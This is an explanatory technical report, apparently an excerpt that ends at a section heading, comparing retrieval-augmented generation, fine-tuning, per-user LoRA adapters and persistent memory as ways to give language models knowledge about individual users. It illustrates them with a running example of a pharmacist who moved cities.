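# Retrieval, Fine-Tuning and Persistent Memory as Sources of User-Specific Knowledge in Language Models

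## What it means for a model to know its user

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and a single model typically answers millions of people. Personalisation means fitting its answers to the person asking. This requires user-specific knowledge, which consists of one user's facts, preferences, habits and current circumstances. Domain knowledge, by contrast, is about a field or an organisation and stays the same whoever asks, such as how two drugs interact or how long a shop accepts returns.

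Engineers have three established ways to give a model knowledge it lacks. They can search a collection of texts and add the relevant passages to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), train the model further (fine-tuning), or keep records about each user and bring them back in later conversations (memory). These three terms don't describe solutions to the same problem, though comparisons usually present them as competing options. One position in the debate holds that only retrieval over a user's own records solves personalisation. Whether that is right depends partly on what the three terms mean.

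Suppose Maya is a vegetarian pharmacist who writes short emails and moved from Leeds to Porto in May. She asks a chat assistant where to eat near home tonight, without mentioning her diet or city. A friend would take both into account. An assistant with no record of her has to ask, guess, or give a generic answer, and one with an old record may recommend a restaurant in Leeds.

### Why a deployed model starts from nothing

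Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. A token, the unit in which a model handles text, is usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) put 100,000 tokens at around 75,000 words. After further training to make the model useful as an assistant, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. It does not keep learning while people use it (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*).

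So Maya's conversation does not change the model's weights. This is a practical advantage, because all customers share one set of weights and any change from her chat would affect the others too.

Weights normally stay fixed outside training, but researchers have begun to loosen this rule. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights inspect and edit them itself, with all training methods blocked. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that ruined them. The task was to repair faults in problem-solving, mainly answers that ran on until they hit the length limit. Nobody used the method to record a fact about a person, and today's assistants do not acquire users' details this way.

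With its weights fixed, a model can otherwise draw only on the text in its context window. The window limits how much text the model can process when producing one answer, and the answer counts towards that limit. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users, explains that the product maintains continuity within a chat by sending the whole conversation through the model again with each new message. When Maya opens a new chat, the model no longer has that text unless something adds it to the new context.

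In May 2023 Anthropic raised Claude's context window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. The current Claude models hold a million, which Anthropic likens to three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and most people's chats with an assistant would take a long time to fill that. Full-history prompting, which puts everything Maya has ever typed into the window, is therefore a serious option. It still requires storage outside the model because, as *CALMem* (2026) notes, each new conversation begins with no memory however large the window is. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall also fall as the token count grows, an effect that engineers call context rot.

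People often call language models "stateless", a misleading term that means only that the weights stay fixed during use. According to Lin, some users mistakenly believe the assistant learns from every chat, while others mistakenly conclude that it retains nothing. Lin separates three places where information can be stored: the weights, the current context, and stores outside the model such as logs, profiles and document collections. A product can therefore keep information about a user between chats even though the model itself does not.

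Maya's words can also reach the weights more slowly, through the training of later models. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a particular setting on. That training goes into a later model that everyone shares, so Maya can't use it to let the assistant know tonight that she lives in Porto.

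### The basic tools

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents a text. A separate model computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows. "Somewhere for dinner" and "restaurant recommendations" share no words, but a good embedding model places them near each other.

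Retrieval-augmented generation uses this to search. Usually, software cuts a collection into passages and computes an embedding for each. When a question arrives, the software computes the question's embedding, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the model's prompt. The model then answers from that prompt, with no change to its weights. The original 2020 system drew its passages from Wikipedia, and later ones may search by keyword or combine keyword and embedding search (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Remember*). This report uses the term document retrieval when the collection serves many users, as a set of manuals or company policies does.

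Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Lin stresses that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skills, so it does not add a separate layer that can be removed. Fine-tuning for each customer would require a separate model for each, and Maya would need her own copy. At two bytes per weight, a 27-billion-weight model takes up 54 gigabytes.

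A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter avoids most of that. The developer leaves the large weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Software can store each pair in its own file and swap one for another over the same frozen model. A per-user adapter is a pair trained on one person's data or generated from that data by a second network.

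Persistent user memory is a store outside the model that contains only one user's data and that the system itself writes, revises and reads across conversations. In the simplest version, which Anthropic describes, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the product inserts the note into the context before the user's first message. Instead of a list of notes, the store can also be a profile summary, a short text that describes the user.

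### Three questions behind three names

Retrieval, fine-tuning and persistent memory can each be described by what holds the knowledge, whose knowledge it is, and who writes it. Comparisons of the three usually conflate these questions, though existing surveys come close to separating them. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by whether information sits in the model's weights or outside them, and by whether it concerns the user or consists of the system's own working results. Han and colleagues ask who decides what to store in each memory design. Combined and adapted to cover shared knowledge, these questions show how much the terms "retrieval", "fine-tuning" and "memory" leave unspecified.

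| Name | What holds the knowledge? | Whose knowledge is it? | Who writes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Text outside the model | Left open | Left open |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Left open | The developer's training run, on data from any source |
| Persistent user memory | Usually text outside the model | One user's | The system, from conversations |

Claims that RAG or fine-tuning can or cannot personalise a model are incomplete unless they specify whose data is used. The same RAG system can retrieve passages from a hospital's drug manual, which are the same for every pharmacist, or from one pharmacist's sent emails. Similarly, a model can be fine-tuned on pharmacy textbooks, or an adapter can be trained on that pharmacist's correspondence.

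Memory systems mostly read stored information the same way RAG does. *Agent Memory* (2026) divides memory systems for AI agents into four types, two of which are forms of RAG. One of these two includes Mem0, a widely used open-source memory tool. According to *H-Mem* (2026), memory systems commonly extract useful items such as preferences and events from past interactions, index them, retrieve the relevant ones when a question comes in and add them to the prompt. The steps after extraction are ordinary retrieval.

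Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe a memory system through three operations on a store M. Formation, F, turns new material φ into candidate memories. Evolution, E, merges them into the store and may resolve conflicts or discard items. Retrieval, R, selects what is relevant to the question q. In simplified notation, the system reads with R(M, q) and updates with M′ = E(F(M, φ)). Classical document retrieval only reads while it serves users, and people maintain the collection separately. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing RAG as typically a read-only lookup in a static collection and a memory system as managing a store that persists and changes.

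The line between RAG and memory is blurry in practice. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers in both areas have claimed HippoRAG as their own, and that many self-described memory systems are tested on question answering over long documents, a typical RAG task. A few memory systems don't search at all, because their notes are short enough to load whole. Even with these exceptions, memory is usually retrieval over a per-user store, plus a writing step. Document search reads from its store in the same way, so the claim that only memory retrieval solves personalisation has to rest on what the store contains and how it gets there.

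Comparisons most often overlook who writes the knowledge about a user, and products already handle this in several ways. Users write ChatGPT's custom instructions themselves. Its saved memories include details that users have asked it to keep, such as a name or a dietary preference. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when they ask about lunch. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list both personal memory stores and fine-tuning as ways for users to shape a model, and regard fine-tuning as the more heavyweight.

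Who has to notice a mistake in the stored facts about a user depends on who writes them. Suppose Maya typed "I live in Leeds" into her custom instructions in January and later moved to Portugal. That line stays until she remembers to change it. A system that writes its own notes could infer the move from a chat about Portuguese rental contracts, but it could also mistake a friend's move for hers.

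### Four kinds of knowledge about a person

Maya's details differ in how a system could learn them and in how they go wrong.

**Stated facts** are things a user says outright that seldom change, such as Maya's job as a pharmacist. Each fits in one sentence, and the system's recall is easy to check because its answer is either right or wrong.

**Preferences** determine which of several acceptable answers suits the user. Maya's vegetarianism is a preference, though it acts as a firm constraint and a taste for quiet restaurants would not. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, uses "I'm vegetarian" as its standard example, and the company evaluates whether later requests for meal ideas produce vegetarian ones. A model that knows a preference must apply it when answering questions that never mention it, not only recite it.

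No single statement captures a user's writing style. If Maya told the assistant that she writes short emails, a note of that would help, but it would leave out how she opens a message, how blunt she is with a supplier, and whether she signs off. These habits show only across many examples of her writing, so a record made of separate facts describes her style less well than it describes her job.

**Circumstances that change** are true only for a period. Maya lives in Porto, but she lived in Leeds until May. Such a fact needs a date, or at least a way to replace it. OpenAI illustrates the problem of outdated locations with a traveller who once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore. After the trip, the traveller asks for takeaway that is still open and gets a list of all-night places in Singapore.

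Other writers classify user knowledge differently. *QUMem* (2026) describes a system that splits a user's history into factual, preference and transferable insight memories. OpenAI treats living near San Francisco as an implicit preference because it affects which suggestions are relevant. That is reasonable for deciding how to use the information, but location changes more often than diet, usually without the user telling the assistant, and this matters when deciding how to store it.

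To answer Maya's request for dinner, a model needs only some of these details, namely her diet and current city, and ideally her neighbourhood. Her job is irrelevant, and her email style would matter only if she then asked for a message to the restaurant. The model also needs information that isn't about her, such as which places in Porto serve vegetarian food and are open this evening. OpenAI says ChatGPT can combine the two by using remembered details such as location or diet to write a better web search query. Maya's question would then become a search for vegetarian restaurants near her address in Porto. If the remembered address is still the one in Leeds, ChatGPT would search for restaurants there instead.

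## The case for shared sources: document retrieval and domain fine-tuning

In that example, ChatGPT uses the remembered address only to choose where to search, and everything it finds comes from public web pages. The case for shared sources rests on this division between personal and public information. Its supporters argue that most of what makes an answer good is domain knowledge, so developers should put their effort into a well-kept collection of documents, or into weights trained on one, that serves every user.

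Maya's job gives them their best example. When she asks whether two drugs interact, the right answer depends on pharmacology, not on her diet, her city or the length of her emails. Knowing more about Maya would not make up for drug information that was ten years old. When her circumstances do matter, she can type them ("vegetarian, near Bolhão, tonight") or save them once in a feature such as ChatGPT's custom instructions.

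Shared sources are also easier to check and govern. A hospital can have an expert review its drug manual before any assistant uses it, and correcting one page corrects the answer for every pharmacist. By contrast, only Maya can reliably tell whether a note about her is wrong. Access is also simpler to control, because an organisation can grant it by job. IBM's *RAG vs. fine-tuning*, a guide from a company that sells AI tools to businesses, says data pipelines must keep employees from reaching data outside their roles.

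According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), RAG is now the default when a company's model has to answer questions about documents the vendor did not train it on.

### From a document to an answer

The 2020 system that gave RAG its name trained its search component and text generator together. Developers can also change only the document collection. *RAGSmith* (2025) explains that this lets them use one model with internal manuals, scientific articles or legal databases without retraining it.

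Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, describe a typical pipeline in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They built it over Wikipedia text about events of 2024.

The software first splits the text into chunks. Their 1,000-token chunks overlapped by 300 tokens, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appeared whole in the next. Chunk length is a compromise because a single embedding blurs together the topics in a long chunk, while a short chunk may say "it is unsafe in pregnancy" without naming the drug.

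The software then computes an embedding for every chunk. The Irvine team scaled each embedding to length one, which makes the dot product u·v equal to the cosine, and stored them in FAISS, a library that finds the nearest embeddings quickly. Both steps happen once, before anybody asks a question.

The software embeds each question and fetches the 20 closest chunks. Adding a keyword score helps with rare terms such as a drug's name. Buskila (2026) combined the scores as 0.6 × embedding score + 0.4 × keyword score in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*.

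The next step is to rerank the chunks with a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one chunk together and outputs a relevance score. It can compare the two word by word, which the embedding model did not do because it processed them separately. A cross-encoder is too slow to run over a whole collection but fast enough for 20 candidates, and the Irvine pipeline kept the four with the highest scores.

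Finally, the software pastes those four chunks into the prompt before the question, with an instruction to answer only from that text. The Irvine prompt also contained three worked examples. Everything the pipeline added about 2024 was in at most 4,000 tokens of text, which a person could read and check.

This design moves the reliability problem from the model to the search. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* warns that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. Newer systems try to recover from such misses. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that decide when to search, search again after reading the first results, or break a complex question into smaller ones.

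### Training the domain into the weights

Domain fine-tuning puts the knowledge into the model ahead of time, so the model doesn't have to search for it when a question arrives. Developers can train on raw text or on question-answer pairs.

Raw-text training, also called continued pretraining, repeats the model's original training on a new collection. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

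L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A token the model rated at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it rated at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so surprising tokens drive most of the change. The developer needs only the documents, with no labelled examples.

Question-answer training usually keeps the same formula but counts only the answer's tokens:

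L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

with q the question and a₁, a₂ and so on the answer. The Irvine team used a narrower version. They attached a classification head to the model, a small added layer that outputs one score z for each multiple-choice option, and minimised

L = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c) ),

where y is the correct option and the sum runs over all options. This loss falls when the correct option's score rises relative to the others.

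Question-answer pairs and documents seem to teach a model different things. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that an eight-billion-weight model learned a set of stories better from synthetic question-answer pairs than from rewritten documents of the same total length, provided each answer came with a short explanation. Pairs about unrelated medical texts also helped when mixed with documents about the stories, so the pairs taught something general about recalling facts and reasoning from them. Pairs about the stories helped more, so they also taught facts.

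### The Irvine comparison

Yang and colleagues compared these routes on facts that could not have been in the models' training data. They split Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States into 200-token passages. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two four-option questions per passage, for a total of over 10,000 questions meant to require combining several facts. They tested three models with about seven billion weights each and training data that ends before 2024. One of them, Llama 2 7B Instruct, was also trained to follow instructions.

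Accuracy on the 2024 questions:

| Model | Base model | After raw-text training | With RAG | After question-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.276 | 0.320 | 0.654 | 0.813 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.278 | 0.329 | 0.672 | 0.832 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 0.326 | 0.392 | 0.753 | 0.884 |

Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so the base models were barely better than chance. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, Mistral's scores correspond to knowing about 3% of the answers for the base model, 9% after raw-text training, 54% with RAG and 75% after question-answer training.

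The RAG result is the easiest to interpret. The same frozen model answered far better when it was given the relevant text. However, the test somewhat favored retrieval. Each question came from a single 200-token passage, so one retrieved 1,000-token chunk could contain every fact needed. Questions in real use may draw on documents that no single search finds together.

These results may understate how well raw-text training works. The team reports splitting the events text into 1,000-token chunks for this run, but it also reports truncating sequences to 300 tokens in its training generally. If both applied, the model was trained on well under half of the events text.

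The 0.813 figure is the hardest to interpret. The models were trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT's, but both sets came from the same passages. A training question with its correct answer marked could therefore contain the fact needed to answer a test question. The models still learned something, but the score measures recall of facts they had practiced in nearly the same format as the test.

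The classification head adds a second problem. The RAG and raw-text models had no training on the question format and chose the option letter they rated most probable as the next token. The question-answer models made 20 passes through thousands of examples, so they could learn patterns in the generated questions, including any in how the correct option is worded, and score higher without knowing more about 2024. Yang and colleagues caution that supervised training may mix the effect of learning the format with that of learning the facts. Separating the two effects would require training the head on questions about other events and testing it on these. A model with such a head also outputs only four scores, so Maya could not ask it an open question.

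Buskila, by contrast, found no significant benefit from retrieval. He compared Gemma 3, a general model with four billion weights, with MedGemma, a version that Google trained further on medical material, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemma scored 46.4% and MedGemma 53.3%. Adding retrieved passages raised Gemma's score to 47.3% and lowered MedGemma's to 51.4%, but neither change was statistically significant.

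The Irvine questions required facts that the models lacked but one passage could supply. Licensing-exam questions mostly describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or next step, so a model has to weigh several findings together, and a retrieved passage may not make that reasoning easier. Buskila also gives two other possible reasons for his result: the models were small, and his collection consisted of explanations written for another exam. He tested one benchmark and one embedding model, so his result doesn't show that RAG fails in medicine. It does suggest that broad domain training can improve a model's handling of a field in ways that a few retrieved passages cannot.

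### How well weights take in new facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, wrote ten paraphrases of each and trained eight open models on the sentences. The training worked across all the model families, though one small model never fully caught up. The models learned to confirm a fact ("Is this the cure?") before they could produce it ("What is the cure?"). Training loss fell steadily, so a developer could not have told from it when the models became able to recall the facts.

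Company documents rarely state each fact in many different ways, which is one reason the process is slow. Developers now generate the repetition artificially. Han, Kim and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write questions, answers and rewritten documents about 265 stories, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on up to 700 million tokens of this text. The trained model scored 67.0% on reading-comprehension questions, against roughly 65% for the original model with RAG. They then refined the method and also applied it to medical and financial documents, and the trained models beat RAG in five of six comparisons.

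That is the strongest evidence for domain fine-tuning, and it corrects an earlier view. As late as 2025, *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* reported that RAG consistently outperformed fine-tuning for both existing and new knowledge. But matching RAG took about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text for a model with 14 billion weights, and 813 times as much for one with 1.7 billion. *DKL* (2026) describes a method that came within 2.24% of its best result using an eighth of its synthetic questions.

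Training and retrieval also work better together than either does alone. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training on synthetic text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22% on questions about a small collection of documents. RAG gave the original model a larger gain of 20.86 points, but the trained model did better when both used RAG. Han, Kim and colleagues report that their trained models, when also given retrieval, had an average relative gain of 9.1% over RAG alone.

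Facts in a model's weights are harder to replace than to add. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer to an open question but still confirmed the old one when asked whether it was true. If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, staff using document retrieval can replace a page, whereas a retrained model might answer "14 days" and then agree with a customer who insists on 30. Further training on unrelated material also damaged the models' ability to produce the facts they had learned more than their ability to recognise them.

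Gekhman and colleagues (2024) also found that teaching a model unfamiliar facts made it get questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and looked for the cause. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it throughout on other facts it knew that were not in the training data. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the team trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed stable.

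Their explanation is interference between similar names. When the model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Kaplan and colleagues treat the weights as a memory that pairs an internal representation k of each subject with its answer. One training step on a new fact then shifts the score of an answer y for an old subject by

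Δs = η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the step size, u_y and u_new are the output directions of the answer y and of the newly taught answer, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the representations of the two subjects overlap. If it is close to zero, the model retains the old fact no matter how many new ones it is taught.

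The experiments support this. The model's score on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million invented places with city-like names, but by at most four when the invented places were named with random codes. Product and drug names resemble existing names far more than random codes do, so domain data is likely to be the damaging kind.

Self-distillation, which adds a penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself, cut the loss from about 15 points to about two, and the model still learned the new facts. The claim that fine-tuning causes hallucination is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is a fair warning about ordinary fine-tuning.

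Models trained on a fact can also fail to answer questions that reverse it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and found that the models could not name the director when given the film, a failure they called the reversal curse. The raw-text loss helps explain this failure. Because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, training raises the probability of the film's title after the director's name, but no term in the loss raises the probability of her name after the title.

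Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind confirmed the effect with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Plain fine-tuning on Berglund's invented celebrities scored near zero on the reversed questions. When the team instead placed the entire training set in the prompt, the unchanged model scored nearly perfectly. They fixed the fine-tuned version by having a model write out reversals and other inferences, then adding these to the training data. Plain fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals on a set of nonsense categories with many connected facts, perhaps because the model could reach the answers through other facts.

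The problem has persisted despite changes in training method. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, again measured close to 0% accuracy on reversals after standard training. One method that hid parts of each sentence, so that the model also had to predict the first name from the rest, raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45%. But a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries in the model's internal representations, so the method seems to have added a second fact without connecting it to the first.

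Retrieval avoids most of this, because the passage is in the prompt and the model can use it in either direction. Retrieval also still helps after a model has trained on the text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to three billion weights and found that retrieving passages from a model's own training data kept 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new ones. Retrieval improved accuracy more in the larger and better-trained models. These models are all very small by current standards, so the trend may not hold at the size of a commercial assistant.

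Commercial support for fine-tuning is also shrinking. When GPT-4 was its main model, OpenAI expected the great majority of organisations to end up with customised models. It cited a custom-trained legal model that produced 83% more factual responses and that attorneys preferred to GPT-4 97% of the time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page now lists 6 January 2027 as the last day any customer can start a new fine-tuning job on its self-serve platform. Newcomers lost access in May 2026. Existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models, whereas a document collection can be used with later models. Developers can still fine-tune open models on their own machines.

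### Maya's question, put to shared sources

Suppose a travel company builds the best possible assistant of this kind, with an excellent guide to Porto's restaurants, a careful retrieval pipeline and a model fine-tuned on Portuguese food. Maya asks it where to eat near home tonight. The guide lists vegetarian restaurants near her flat, but neither the guide nor the training data includes her address or diet, so the search has no basis for matching "near home" to a location or ranking a vegetarian place above a steakhouse.

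Better shared documents would not personalise the answer. The probability of an answer y is p(y | x, R(D, x); θ), where x is the prompt, R(D, x) is the set of passages retrieved from the collection D, and θ is the assistant's weights. If Maya and a meat-eating neighbour type the same prompt, x, D and θ are the same for both, so each possible answer has the same probability for both. They may get different restaurant recommendations by chance, but the difference cannot reflect who they are. To personalise the answer, something about the user has to enter x, θ or D.

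IBM defines RAG as connecting a model to an organisation's proprietary database and fine-tuning as optimising a model for domain-specific tasks. It compares the model to an amateur cook, RAG to a cookbook and fine-tuning to a cooking course. Both methods, as described, improve the model's command of a subject but give it no information about individual users.

The standard answer from this position is to change the input x, which works for Maya's dinner. If she adds that she is vegetarian and lives in Bonfim, the pipeline can search for exactly that. The reversal experiments also support this approach, since models used facts far more flexibly when they appeared in the prompt than when they had been learned through fine-tuning. Typing one line also avoids the risks of a system keeping notes about her.

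But Maya did not add that line. People leave out what a friend would already know, and they can't always tell which details would change an answer. She could save the line in her standing instructions, but those are already a small per-user store, and she has to keep it up to date herself.

Changing θ for one user means a per-user adapter, which is a different proposal from domain fine-tuning. Defenders of document retrieval have a good reply based on D, since RAG can search one person's files as well as manuals. The company could index Maya's emails, calendar and notes, and the same pipeline would then find her new address in a message to her landlord.

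The reply is correct, but it means shared sources are not enough. To use Maya's files for her and hide them from everyone else, the software has to restrict each search to what the person asking may see. IBM's role-based rule gives every pharmacist the same manual, but a rule that admits only one person makes the collection a per-user store. Maya's answer then comes partly from the shared guide and partly from her own records.

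Much of the governance advantage disappears as well. No expert checks Maya's inbox for accuracy, as one would check a drug manual, and the inbox was never written as a reference work. An email from March gives her address in Leeds, and one from June gives an address in Porto. Both match a search for where she lives, and no step in the pipeline marks the older one as out of date.

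## The case for training the user into the weights

Those emails also show how Maya writes, which a search for an address would not reveal. Her style is apparent only across many messages, so supporters of per-user training want to fine-tune the model's weights on a few hundred of them until it writes as she does. In the notation of the dinner example, they would give Maya her own θ.

Later work builds on the case Tan, Zeng and colleagues made in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024). They argue that one person's history is so small that a search often finds nothing close to the question and returns irrelevant passages, which distract the model. In their example, a model had to predict how a person would tag a new film. The model with retrieval received a few loosely related past items and chose the wrong tag. A model trained on the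 person's whole history chose "based on a book", a tag this person used often.

The example is weaker evidence for training than it looks, because a one-line profile summary in the prompt ("often tags films as based on a book") would give the model the same pattern without changing its weights. The case for training is stronger for habits that are hard to describe in one line, such as Maya's writing style.

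An adapter also adds no text to the prompt. Retrieved passages and profiles take up context that the conversation could use, and they give the model more to process before it can answer. Because an adapter is a small file, Maya could keep it on her own device and use it with a model running there, without sending her emails to anyone. This last argument doesn't apply to a hosted assistant, because the company's computers would need the adapter too.

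In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) proposes a model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences, so that it can act for them and screen their messages for manipulation. He thinks prompting a frozen model will never achieve this, because context windows are limited and training has made the model a generic assistant. He would instead keep updating the weights as the person's data arrives, and have the system ask questions to learn their preferences. He rates his thesis as only "possible".

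### How a small adapter changes a large matrix

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the total change from training. ΔW has the same dimensions as W₀, so an unrestricted change for Maya would require storing another matrix of that size.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that a useful ΔW is much simpler than its size suggests. Earlier work had found that large models can adapt to a task by moving along relatively few directions. Hu and his co-authors therefore assumed that ΔW has low rank, meaning that its outputs vary along only a few independent directions. Any matrix of rank r is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. So instead of training ΔW and hoping it comes out simple, they trained the two factors directly:

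W = W₀ + BA.

For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix described earlier, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million frozen ones in the matrix itself. In general, an adapter of rank r has r × (inputs + outputs) trained numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, while the full matrix has inputs × outputs. For a given rank, the saving therefore grows with the size of the matrix.

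Writing out the calculation for an input x makes the restriction visible:

h = W₀x + BAx = W₀x + Σᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to 8.

Here aᵢ is a row of A and bᵢ is a column of B. Each row measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and the model adds the matching column to the output in proportion. One pair might respond to the end of an email and push the model towards stopping without a sign-off. Real pairs are rarely that easy to interpret, but a rank-8 adapter has only eight per matrix.

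Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Starting both matrices at zero would stall training, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.

After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ once and run the result as an ordinary model with no loss of speed. To switch users, software subtracts one person's BA and adds another's. Servers normally save time by processing many requests together, but, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a server can't easily process another user's request in the same batch once Maya's adapter is merged into the matrix. Keeping the adapters separate and choosing one per request avoids this problem but adds some delay.

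### One adapter per user

The 2024 method, One PEFT Per User, applies this to people in two stages. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes LoRA.

In the first stage, the developer fine-tunes a shared model on data from users other than the target users, so that it can do the task, such as writing a title for a scientific abstract. This matters for the same reason that the question format mattered in the Irvine comparison. If the shared model can already do the task, a user's adapter can use its capacity to learn about the user.

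In the second stage, software turns one person's history into training examples. Where the history contains inputs and the person's own outputs, each becomes a pair (x, y). For a researcher, x is an abstract and y is the title she gave the paper. For Maya, x could be an email she received and y the reply she sent. The adapter's matrices B_u and A_u then change to reduce

L_u = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; W₀ + B_u A_u),

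where the outer sum runs over her history. The formula is the same as for question-answer training on a domain, with two differences: the data comes from one person, and everything except her adapter stays frozen.

Some user histories contain only text, with no paired inputs. For example, the task might be to rephrase a new message in a person's voice, but the history is just that person's old tweets. In these cases, the method falls back to training on the raw text.

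Tan and his co-authors also trained versions that retrieve a user's past items, with or without a profile summary. When training on a given item, these versions search only what the person wrote before it. Combining the adapter with retrieved text and profiles worked best overall, so they treated the adapter as a supplement to a per-user store. They also noted that a user who adds retrieval has to show her history to whoever runs the model, and so loses part of the privacy that made the adapter attractive.

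### Generating the adapter instead of training it

One PEFT Per User needs a training run for every person, and another whenever the adapter becomes outdated. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this per-user training in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*. They used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Called Profile-to-PEFT, it takes a description of a person and outputs a finished adapter.

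The base model first reads the user's history and writes a summary of it. A search then finds the past interactions most relevant to the current request (two by default), and software adds them to the summary. Because the request affects which interactions the search returns, the same person can get a slightly different adapter for each question.

An embedding model, which stays frozen, converts this profile into a single embedding, e. The hypernetwork has to produce different matrices for different places in the language model, so it also needs to know which place it is working on. For that, the designers attach two learned markers to e. One identifies the module, meaning the kind of matrix, and the other identifies the layer:

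φ = [e, module marker, layer marker].

The hypernetwork is a plain feed-forward network. It maps φ to one long vector, which is split and reshaped into A and B for that location. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that vector would have 65,536 entries. Processing all locations as a batch produces the complete adapter in one forward pass.

Most of the method's advantage lies in how the hypernetwork learns. Call its weights ω and the adapter it generates G_ω. For each training user, the researchers split the history at a time t, build the profile from what came before t, and measure how well the adapted model predicts what the person did afterwards:

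L(ω) = average over users u of L( W₀ + G_ω(profile of u before t), interactions of u from t on ).

Training backpropagates the error through the frozen language model and the generated adapter, and updates only the hypernetwork's parameters, ω. The hypernetwork learns from many people a general rule for turning a description of someone into weights that predict what that person writes next, whereas a per-user adapter learns to reproduce one person's past writing. The rule also applies to people who were not in the training data, so a new user requires no further training.

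Shuffling the profiles among users made the output clearly worse, confirming that the hypernetwork was using them. Most of the benefit came from the written summary, with the retrieved interactions adding less. Training on more kinds of users helped, but adding more users of the same kinds made little difference.

The design depends on stored text, which is awkward for anyone who sees weights as an alternative to it. Everything the adapter contains about Maya comes from her profile, so a detail missing from the profile can't reach the weights. The system still has to keep, summarise and search her history, but the result goes into matrices instead of the prompt.

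### Moving the generator onto the phone

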